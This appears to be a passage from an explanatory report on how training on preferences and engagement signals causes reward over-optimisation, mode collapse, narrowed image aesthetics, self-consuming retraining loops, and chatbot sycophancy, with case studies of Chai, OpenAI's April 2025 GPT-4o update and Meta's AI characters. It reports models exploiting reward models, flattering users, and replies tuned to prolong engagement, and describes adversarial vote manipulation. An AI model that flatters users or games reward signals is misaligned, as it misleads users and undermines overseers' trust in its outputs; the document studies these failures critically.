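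Raychev and colleagues also found that a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model gave better stories. Cutting the penalty's β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. This shows that a strong penalty can prevent much of the possible improvement, but it doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, since these runs may have ended before quality would have started to fall. All these ratings come from a gold model that imitates Reddit votes. When the researchers asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the model trained with quick judges in 42 of them, which is little better than chance.

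Other researchers have tried to build reward models that are harder to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared its own design with the usual Bradley–Terry reward model by having each pick the best of up to 405 replies. Of the three reward models tested, the usual one gave its picks the highest scores, but a separate gold model rated those picks lowest and the new design's picks highest. Picking the best of 405 replies is fairly mild optimisation, so the test doesn't show whether the new design would remain hard to exploit in a long training run.

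*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) replaces the single score for an image with a yes-or-no verdict based on written criteria. Its rewards fluctuated much less during training than those from ordinary reward models, which is useful but isn't evidence of better pictures.

### How good replies become the same reply

In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line at the point when the gold model rated the writer most highly. The gold model compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise an opening for appearing in hundreds of other stories.

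This is mode collapse, which, unlike over-optimisation, can happen even if the reward model makes no mistakes. If one joke about coffee is very slightly better than all the others, a chatbot asked for a coffee joke gets the highest average reward by telling that one every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the general argument that if training only maximises reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on a single output, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

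The KL penalty is supposed to prevent uniform output by keeping the model close to a reference model whose output is still varied, but a weak penalty may not be enough.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks at tasks where each output either passes or fails. In principle, a model could leave out the failures and keep all the rest of the reference model's variety. But a real network may not be able to do this exactly, and then it has to trade variety against reliability.

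Suppose one version of a chatbot tells many different jokes, 99% of which pass, and has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the reference model. Another version tells one joke that always passes and has a divergence of 10. If β is 0.01, the varied version scores 0.99 − 0.005 = 0.985 after the penalty and the repetitive one scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If β is 0.0005, the varied version scores just under 0.990 and the repetitive one scores 0.995, so a pass rate one percentage point higher is enough to favour the repetitive version. The paper predicts this effect only qualitatively and doesn't estimate how weak the penalty must be in a commercial model.

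*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained models often settle on a few outcomes even when others are equally good, and attributes this to maximising expected reward. Researchers have tried to preserve variety by rewarding randomness, limiting how much the model changes at each step, and adding a bonus for unfamiliar outputs. These methods all add something to the objective, because average reward alone does not favour variety.

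Users see one reply at a time, so they are unlikely to notice that a model's output has become uniform. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that the problem persists because tuning often makes the default output look much better, while the loss of variety shows up only across a large collection. It also describes side effects that an ordinary user might take for quirks, such as models that keep steering unrhymed poems towards rhyme. After tuning, raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choices more random, restores little of the lost variety.

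Fiction makes the sameness easy to count. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes models as having recognisable habits, such as a heroine called Elara in stories by Google's Gemma. It also cites research by Liu that traced the loss of variety to the DPO stage of training, after an earlier stage of imitating example answers had preserved it. After training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test got answers that all meant the same thing. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so a model should give the same correct answer every time. The comparison between training stages is more informative than this figure, and so are the names, since a story has no correct name for its heroine.

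### A taste for the familiar

A reward model can also favour typical outputs because its human raters do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process. They model a rater's score as

score = true merit + w × log(probability under the reference model),

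where w measures how much the rater favours predictable text. Adding this to the usual training objective gives a best possible model that chooses among equally good replies in proportion to

(probability under the reference model)^(1 + w/β),

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty.

A reference model might tell two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time. If w is zero, the split stays at 60 to 40 after training. If w is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the raters' slight preference for the familiar joke shifts the split to about 92 to 8. Lowering β, which optimises the model harder, makes the same bias skew the split further.

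*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias using 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public collection in which raters scored both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two replies in each pair had the same correctness score. The paper reports that the reply more predictable to a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated w of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

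It is less certain that this is a bias. Two replies can be equally correct while one is better organised, and well-organised text may be both easier to predict and more helpful. Some of the estimated w could therefore reflect real merit. The estimates also use the average predictability per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. This means one can't calculate how much variety a chatbot will lose by putting 0.57 into the formula.

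Model judges may share this taste, according to research reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

Much of the lost variety seems to be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt, for example by asking for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The most typical answer to that request is a varied list. In creative writing, this method raised measured diversity to 1.6–2.1 times that of an ordinary request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

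The probabilities may not matter much, however. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse. With up to 1,000 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 94.1% of the possible answers when asked only for answers and 92.2% when also asked for probabilities, while a small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from asking for a list. It also means that the alternatives are still in the model, although someone who asks for one joke will rarely see them.

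### The best average or the best picture

A high average is the wrong target for people who generate many outputs and keep one. Gwern says of Midjourney that he wants a model whose best image out of 100 beats everything else, and doesn't need one that wins more than half of random comparisons.

The model that wins more single comparisons can be the worse choice for someone who makes many pictures and keeps the best. Suppose a safe image generator makes pictures with an average quality of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while an adventurous one averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If quality follows a bell curve and raters judge it perfectly, the safe generator wins about 74% of comparisons between single pictures, so a developer guided by votes would choose it. But someone who makes four pictures and keeps the best gets a quality of about 6.5 on average from either generator. With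 100 pictures, the best averages about 7.3 from the safe generator and 8.8 from the adventurous one.

Gwern notes that training for the best of a batch is harder mathematically, since the usual methods rely on a reward that changes smoothly. It also depends on the user being able to spot the best picture and willing to look through the rest. Someone who needs a single illustration for a slide is better off with the safe generator.

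After rating many images, Gwern also noticed his standards slipping and had to force himself not to vote for glossy, well-made but unoriginal ones. This is one person's account of an interface he disliked, but if other raters tire in the same way, collecting more votes from each could make the bias worse.

### How image reward models score *The Scream*

The reward models used to train image generators give much higher scores to conventionally beautiful images. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) used one such model, HPSv3, to score Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The painting received 5.23, whereas attractive AI-generated images typically score between 10 and 15.

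A single painting is weak evidence, especially since HPSv3 was trained mainly on photographs and AI images. The researchers also scored about 10,000 real artworks, and some of the reward models scored these lower than pictures from early image generators such as DALL-E mini. Guo and colleagues accept that this may be partly because the artworks differ from the models' training data, but argue that training a generator on such scores will discourage these styles whatever the reason.

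Their main experiment avoids the problem by using only generated images. They took 300 ordinary captions, such as one describing motorcyclists leaning into a turn, and used a language model to rewrite each one to request qualities that people usually mark down, such as blur, gloom or a cluttered composition. Image generators then made one picture from each version of the caption, and the reward models had to pick the picture that better fitted the rewritten one. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, which agreed well with human checks.

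HPSv3 picked the right picture 38% of the time, and its predecessor HPSv2.1 picked it 57% of the time. PickScore, another reward model, was right 85% of the time. CLIP and BLIP, two older programs that measure only how well an image matches a text, were right 91% and 97% of the time. Since these simpler programs did well, the rewritten captions can't have been too hard to understand. Developers built several of the reward models from CLIP and BLIP, which suggests that training on human preferences made those models worse at this task.

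The picture made for the rewritten caption was usually the right answer, so a program could get a high percentage by always choosing it. On a second measure that corrects for this, where guessing scores 0.5, BLIP still scores 0.89, PickScore 0.71 and HPSv3 0.39.

The generators differed just as much. Guo and colleagues scored every picture with HPSv3 against the original caption, so a large drop means the generator made a less conventional picture when asked to. The average score for Flux Dev, a widely used generator, fell from 12.2 to 9.1. The average for DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained further on HPSv2.1 and on how well images match their captions, fell only from 13.9 to 12.8. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture for the unusual caption fitted that caption no better than its ordinary picture did.

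The effect varied between models. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore also made more conventional pictures than its base model, but it was not significantly worse at following unusual captions. Flux Krea, which a design team trained to its own taste instead of the average taste, followed unusual captions better than any other Flux model in the test. It started from a less processed version of Flux, so the team's taste may not be the reason. The results are good evidence against optimising hard for an average aesthetic score, but weaker evidence against training on preferences in general.

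The question raters are asked also matters. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people with postgraduate training compared pairs of images and judged only which better matched a description. Most pairs of raters agreed moderately or substantially. A developer could therefore collect ratings of accuracy and beauty separately, and avoid rewarding a generator for an attractive image that ignores the description.

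### Is this just what people want?

Someone might object that this output is fine because people chose the glossy picture and the familiar joke, and that critics who call it slop are complaining about popular taste.

This argument has some merit, because many people want just one picture, and a dependable, pleasant default suits them. Guo and colleagues tested whether generators can follow an unusual request, but did not measure how many people would make one. Their results also show, however, that developers can offer a pleasant default without giving up the ability to follow unusual requests. Google's Nano Banana scored 12.1 on ordinary captions, about the same as Flux Dev, and dropped to 2.7 when asked for something unconventional.

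Another problem with the reply is that a vote for one item isn't a vote for a collection made up only of such items. Each vote compares two items at a particular moment, and no voter gets to choose between a varied collection and a uniform one. A diner who prefers chocolate cake to rhubarb tart, for example, hasn't asked for every restaurant in town to stop serving tart.

Training on everyone's votes also averages different tastes together. If half of users want sombre pictures and half want cheerful ones, the generator may produce something in between that is nobody's first choice. Guo and colleagues cite the same complaint from the developers of Flux Krea.

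Some votes may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators who have no opinion will still give a rating if the task requires one, and that under time pressure they rely on superficial features. A developer could check for this by showing people the same pair again a week later, or by rewording the question. If many votes change, they are poor evidence of what people want.

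A developer could test the larger claim by showing people 20 pictures from each of two generators and asking which set they prefer. A better test would randomly assign users to a varied or a uniform generator for several months, then let them try both and choose which to keep. If they chose the uniform one, the critics would have to accept that they were objecting to other people's taste. But if users kept the varied generator after voting for the glossy picture in single comparisons, the developer would have drawn the wrong conclusion from their votes.

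Even that test would miss the views of people who didn't make the request. A writer who uses a chatbot for one short story may be happy with a heroine called Elara. An editor who receives 50 such stories in a month will notice the repeated name, but the chatbot's developer never asks the editor for a rating.

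## What happens when liked outputs train the next model

A writer who likes a chatbot's story may publish it online, where another developer can collect it as training data. If the heroine is called Elara, the next chatbot's training data then includes another heroine with that name.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, by Damien Ferbach and three colleagues, uses Midjourney to illustrate this loop. A user types "butterfly going to the bathroom", Midjourney generates four pictures, and the user asks for a larger version of one. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images, contains only the enlarged pictures, so training on it leaves out the ones users passed over. If users then pick favourites from the new model's pictures, the loop can start again.

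### How this differs from model collapse

Early research on models that train on their own output mostly left out selection. If a developer trains each model on random samples from the previous one, errors build up and rare kinds of output disappear by chance, even if nobody prefers one output over another. This is what people usually mean by model collapse.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are crowd-pleasing and half are plain. If each new model trains on 1,000 unfiltered samples from the previous one, the crowd-pleasing share would typically move by about 1.6 percentage points per generation, and would be as likely to fall as to rise. If users select the samples and prefer the crowd-pleasing type, its share tends to rise. The result can resemble mode collapse within a single training run, but it builds up over several models.

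To see how fast the share can rise, suppose users see random pairs of outputs and the crowd-pleasing one wins 60% of mixed pairs. The winners form the whole training set for the next model. If p is the current crowd-pleasing share, both outputs are crowd-pleasing with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1−p). The next generation's share is therefore

p′ = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1−p) = p + 0.2p(1−p).

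The share of crowd-pleasing outputs rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%. It passes 90% in generation 11 and keeps moving towards 100%. Users still choose the plain output in 40% of mixed pairs, but by generation 11 only about a sixth of pairs are mixed, so they rarely get the choice.

### Retraining as preference optimisation

Ferbach and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their setup, users choose among K independent outputs, and an output's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. This rule extends the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward has an upper limit and never changes, and the next model perfectly reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs.

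When K is very large, each round of retraining multiplies an output's probability by e^r and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After t rounds,

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) × e^(t × r(x)).

This is also the ideal solution of the penalised RLHF objective with β = 1/t. In the earlier example of chatty and plain replies, ten rounds of curation would have the same effect as β = 0.1, and the chatbot would give the chatty reply almost every time. Each round has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even if the developer never built a reward model or chose a value for β.

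The average reward can't fall under these assumptions. More precisely, Ferbach and colleagues showed that

next average of e^r ≥ current average of e^r + ((K−1)/K) × variance of e^r / maximum of e^r.

In the two-type example, e^r can be 1 for plain outputs and 1.5 for crowd-pleasing ones, which gives the 60% win rate. Starting from an even split, the inequality guarantees that the average of e^r rises by at least 0.021, and it actually rises from 1.25 to 1.275. This improvement comes from differences in reward between outputs, which retraining gradually removes. In the limit, the average reaches the highest level available in the first model and the variance of the reward falls to zero.

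Variety can survive this if many outputs tie for the highest reward. For example, if users cared only whether a picture showed a plane, all sorts of planes would remain, in their original proportions. But exact ties are unlikely when people judge the whole picture, and according to the theorem, even slightly less popular outputs disappear. The process is slower when users choose among fewer outputs, because with K options, no output can become more than K times as common in one generation.

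The researchers also tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of users. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500 based on the classifier's scores. When the score was the probability that a picture showed a plane, the generator collapsed to producing planes within ten rounds.

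In a second test, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded pictures that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed. This score wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. Users who favour pictures that are easy to recognise could similarly make some subjects rarer without disliking them.

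### What fresh data changes

Adding fresh data to the two-type example stops the complete takeover. Let f be the fraction of each training set that comes from a fixed outside source, half of it crowd-pleasing:

p′ = 0.5f + (1−f) × [p + 0.2p(1−p)].

| Fresh data in each training set | Crowd-pleasing share in generation 11 | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 100% |
| 1% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 76% | 79% |
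| 20% | 67% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |

As little as 1% fresh data keeps the plain type from disappearing, but keeping the mix close to even takes much more. Fresh data also makes the starting point irrelevant in the long run. With 10% fresh data, a model that starts at 99% crowd-pleasing falls to 79%.

Fresh data has to differ from what the loop already produces. If it comes from a web that is already 80% crowd-pleasing, a 10% supply leaves the long-run share of crowd-pleasing material at about 92%.

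Ferbach and colleagues proved that when reference data is mixed into training, the model's average reward still ends up higher than that of the reference data. They also proved a limit on how far the model can drift from that data, provided curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs each user chooses among. When users choose among four pictures, as on Midjourney, the condition requires more than three quarters of the training set to be reference data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the two-type example stabilizes with far less reference data. In their confidence experiment, where two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

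A developer can get more from a limited supply of real data by choosing it carefully. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of a CIFAR-10 generator's output when the simulated users started out preferring planes. With half of the training data drawn evenly from real photographs of all ten classes, each of the four fell to between 5.9% and 7.7%. With a third real data, weighted to protect those classes, they stayed between 8.4% and 11.3% after 20 rounds. The researchers chose in advance which classes to protect, which is harder for a developer who hasn't yet noticed what users are filtering out.

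### Careless and malicious votes

Random voting errors slow this process but don't change its outcome. If 20% of votes in the two-type example are flipped at random, the crowd-pleasing type wins 56% of mixed pairs instead of 60%. Without fresh data, its share passes 90% only in generation 18. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves more generally that the average reward still improves when raters have different tastes and choose inconsistently.

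Deliberate manipulation can do more harm. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that pays people to pick the wrong outputs on a rival's platform. They prove that the rival's model still improves for genuine users if the attackers' rewards correlate positively with those users' rewards, but this guarantee no longer holds if the correlation is negative.

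In their CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users preferred planes, then cars, and so on down to trucks. With 20% of the preference labels flipped at random, the average reward rose slightly at first, then fluctuated, and results varied a lot between runs. When an algorithm chose which 20% to flip, the model mostly produced classes near the bottom of the users' ranking. Image quality didn't get noticeably worse.

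Adding real photographs moved the mix closer to that of the real data, but not closer to what users wanted. So fresh data limits the damage from bad votes but doesn't recover the information that good votes would have provided. The attack also depends on the company knowing users' tastes well and getting its votes into the rival's training data, so the result shows that such an attack is possible, not that it is likely.

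The theorem doesn't depend on the attackers' motives, so the same condition applies if some voters innocently reward flattery while others reward accuracy. The condition measures the correlation among the model's current outputs, which can change from one generation to the next.

### When the owner and the public take turns

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) adds a second judge. The model's owner selects outputs from the dataset and trains a new model on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, and its choices join the dataset for the next round. Both judges have fixed tastes, and the original human data eventually becomes a negligible share of the dataset.

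The types of output that remain in the long run depend on which ones the owner and the public each rank first. If both rank landscapes and portraits equal first, those two types remain and all others disappear exponentially fast. If both have the same single favourite, only that type remains, and variety is lost fastest. If the owner ranks landscapes and portraits equal first while the public ranks portraits and cats equal first, only portraits remain.

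If the owner and the public share no favourite, then under the theorem the public's preferences decide only which of the owner's favourites wins. Suppose the owner likes landscapes and portraits best, while the public likes cats best and prefers portraits to landscapes. Portraits win.

That last result depends on how the public's choices get back into training. If both judges choose from very large sets and the next round starts with exactly what the public kept, their effects multiply, and the output with the highest *sum* of rewards wins, whoever chooses first. For example, if the owner gives landscapes and portraits 3 points each and cats 2.9, while the public gives them 0, 1 and 5, cats win with 7.9. This simpler loop agrees with the theorem when the judges share a favourite, but when their favourites differ, the owner has no veto.

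Falahati and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a small older language model, using judges whose preferences depended only on a reply's word count. When the judges disagreed completely, replies settled at around four words. The paper's text gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words, but a caption gives it as three to four, so the experiments don't show whether four words was a compromise or what the owner preferred.

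The paper's impossibility theorem says that when the judges' sets of favourites differ, this kind of repeated selection can't have all of the following properties:

- Outputs that only the owner ranks first and outputs that only the public ranks first both keep a share.
- Swapping the two judges' preferences makes no difference to the result.
- The result doesn't depend on what the first model happened to produce.

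A developer who adds expert judges because users are narrowing the range of the model's outputs may therefore narrow it further. If every output needs approval from both groups, the experts can remove bad outputs that users like, but they can't bring back good ones that users keep rejecting.

The same four researchers found a partial way round this in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026). For each selection, they pick one of two judges at random and let that judge decide alone. They proved that, when judges choose from a large set, both judges' favourites can survive if the favourites are distinct enough and each judge decides often enough. Variety survives because a rare output that one judge loves beats the common ones whenever that judge chooses.

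Pairs don't work nearly as well. Suppose an expert always picks a careful answer when one is available, while users always reject it. If careful answers are a small share p of outputs, about 2p of all pairs contain one. If the expert judges a fraction q of the pairs, careful answers make up about 2qp of the winners, so they become more common only if the expert judges more than half of the pairs. With sets of four, the expert needs to judge only more than a quarter of the sets. An occasional expert vote between two outputs would therefore slow the decline of careful answers but not stop it.

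The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that a second judge needs a lot of influence to preserve variety. The paper's measure of variety can be converted into an equivalent number of equally common classes. A single judge left the generator with about one class, as did two judges when one of them decided only 30% of the time. Two judges with equal influence left it with the equivalent of three classes, and five judges with equal influence left it with about five.

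### How realistic the loop is

The claims about where these loops end up are theorems, and the experiments cover much less. On CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues ran ten rounds and Wei, Xie and colleagues ran 20, using programs instead of human judges. JourneyDB is evidence that people's choices enter public datasets. But none of these papers follows a commercial model from one generation to the next, so they don't show how much of a product's recognisable style comes from this loop.

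Several of the assumptions make the loop look stronger than it probably is. The theorems of Ferbach and Falahati assume that tastes stay fixed, but people may tire of a style or come to like it through exposure. They also assume that the model generates outputs without a prompt. Asking Midjourney for a gloomy harbour limits which images can be selected, although users still decide which gloomy harbours get into the dataset.

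The least plausible assumption is that new data completely replaces the old. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calls this highly unrealistic because the old internet data remains available after a model is trained. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied simple linear models trained without curation. Error grew steadily with each generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed below a fixed limit when the data accumulated.

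Accumulating data also slows the two-type loop. If a developer keeps the original data and adds an equally large batch of winners each generation, the crowd-pleasing share reaches only about 60% after 11 generations and would take tens of thousands of generations to reach 90%. The share would rise faster if each new batch were larger than the last, as may happen as more AI output appears on the web. Keeping old data doesn't help if a filter discards the useful parts before training, a problem that *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses.

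In practice, models also train on one another's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, proved that in this setting, curating one model's outputs more heavily can make that model fit its own users' preferences less well. The curated outputs change what a second model learns, and the second model's outputs then become training data for the first. With enough real data the system stabilizes, but not necessarily where either model's users would like.

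Developers can also check outputs for quality before training on them, for example by running code or asking an expert to correct an essay. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that such checks improve the model early on, but that in the long run the model converges on what the verifier knows. If the verifier has a consistent bias, the model learns that too.

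## Chatbots trained on thumbs and continued conversation

Chai is an app where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company behind it published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), an early account of a commercial chatbot tuned to keep people talking. OpenAI and Meta later used similar signals from users on a much larger scale.

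### Chai's reply picker

Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The resulting chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model picked the one the user saw. The researchers didn't train the chatbot itself on users' reactions.

The reward model was trained on user behavior. One label recorded whether the conversation continued, and in its simplest form it marked every reply as engaging except the last one before the user left. Another recorded whether the user pressed a button for a different reply. Chai also asked users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars, but 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings made no clear difference to how long people chatted.

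The continuation label counts every ending as a failure. If a user says she needs to sleep, a reply wishing her good night gets a 0, while a cliffhanger that keeps her up for another hour gets a 1.

Chai compared three reward models over 30 days, giving each to a separate group of new users. The percentages below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model, so if 10% of users would otherwise still be active on day 30, a 30% gain means that 13% are.

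| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the weakest effect on whether people came back. Chai's usual first test measured conversation length over 12 hours, so the company would have chosen this model based on that test. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to the writing. It fell by 3% when the researchers added a one-second delay to each reply.

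Chai measured only usage and user ratings. Nobody asked independent readers whether the stories had improved, or asked users whether they were glad to have spent the month this way. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and return more often when they find the replies captivating. This assumption is reasonable for entertainment, but people also return to activities they wish they spent less time on.

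Picking the best of four replies is very light optimisation, so the decline that Gao and colleagues found under heavy optimisation would be unlikely here. Chai's paper is also unfinished, with an X in place of some figures. Still, Chai tested its reward models on randomly drawn groups of live users, and the largest gain in retention, 30.3%, has a margin of error of ±4.5 points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

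At OpenAI, users' reactions changed the chatbot itself. The company's engineers had several candidate improvements to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, including better use of user feedback, better memory and more recent data. Each looked beneficial on its own, so the engineers combined them in one update, which reached all users on 25 April.

OpenAI believes these changes, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

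Giving more weight to thumbs can make training favour flattery, even if the scores for each reply stay the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary reward, but two points higher on predicted thumbs. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and thumbs have 20%, the flattering reply finishes 0.4 points behind. At 60% and 40%, it finishes 0.2 points ahead.

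OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each of the changes may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs reward is therefore a likely cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it was the only one.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in its A/B test, which randomly gives some people the new model and others the old one, seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

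*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had A/B tested several versions of the update, and the winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the problem before launch, and a better sycophancy test would have helped mainly by giving them a score to weigh against the A/B results.

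Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

It isn't obvious why a model that won its A/B test caused such an outcry. The people who complained may not have been typical, and neither account shows that the average user had turned against HH. Praise may also lose its appeal once people see that everyone gets it, and someone in an A/B test has little chance to notice that. A reporter for Fortune (2025) enjoyed it when ChatGPT called ideas for an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer", but then began to wonder whether it would ever point out a second-rate idea.

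Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version that OpenAI had restored. OpenAI kept that version because it was better than earlier ones at maths, science and coding. OpenAI says that its experts try out every new model before launch, so they had presumably tried this one too. They were right about HH, but that doesn't mean they reliably catch sycophantic models.

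### What OpenAI promised, and what critics said

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first, shorter post, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs as a reward.

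According to the employees, HH also did well on daily return rates, which might seem to measure long-term satisfaction. To catch the problem, OpenAI would have had to ask people some time later whether the advice had helped, or have someone check the replies.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). The *Times* investigation later gave this some support, reporting that return rates had become an important measure of success by April 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at whether people return because that shows they find ChatGPT useful.

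People may return to a product because it is useful or because they depend on it, and return visits alone don't show which. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. But a company can't assume that its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

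OpenAI calls its experts' hands-on trials "vibe checks". In this case the experts noticed something that the measurements had missed, and OpenAI's mistake was to overrule them. Simon Willison objected to the testing and took the term as more evidence that the whole industry relies on vibes. He has a point, since unwritten impressions are hard to compare from one release to the next.

The worst reported harms involve mental health crises. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had one during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some of these cases occurred outside the few days when HH was live, and this kind of reporting can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

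### User signals at OpenAI after the rollback

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Many complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the goals he circulated included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

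Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" in early December, mainly because of competition from Google, and that OpenAI's chief operating officer publicly acknowledged it. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a *Wall Street Journal* article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that describes Altman's memo. In the memo, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LMArena's public ranking as an example.

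The article also suggests that users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o long before the thumbs reward of April 2025. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT shows people two replies and asks which they prefer. People who had worked on the model told the *Journal* that OpenAI had trained it heavily on these choices, using a method known internally as "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained this way improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LMArena. The same people said some colleagues had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

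These sources are anonymous, but their account fits other research on public votes. The votes may still have been useful, because a reply can be clearer or better suited to the person without containing more science, and tests of science and reasoning wouldn't detect that.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training so that feedback signals wouldn't become too powerful. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. These statements show that user feedback still had a role in December 2025, but not how much weight it carried or who the experts were.

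OpenAI then announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that some of them were protesting because they found GPT-5.2 cold. The protests show why a company might be tempted to bring back some of the qualities it had removed, though retiring a model doesn't show how OpenAI trains the next one.

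### How Meta measured fifteen versions

Nie and colleagues give much more detail about Meta's AI characters than OpenAI has given about ChatGPT. Meta built seven versions for internal testing between January and July 2024, launched the characters publicly at the end of July, and released eight more versions by spring 2025.

Each round resembled the retraining loops in the previous section, because the best replies from recent models became training examples for the next one. But Meta also mixed in the original post-training data for Llama 3.1, the general-purpose model it started from. This would have worked like the fresh data that keeps such loops from running to an extreme.

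Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Some read finished conversations and ranked alternative final replies. Others chatted with a character and chose between two replies at each turn. They also marked needless refusals and formulaic replies, and rewrote poor ones. Meta trusted their judgments more than users' clicks because it could control who judged what and under which guidelines. The reward was less noisy than clicks but had the same goal, because the annotators ranked replies by how *engaging* they were.

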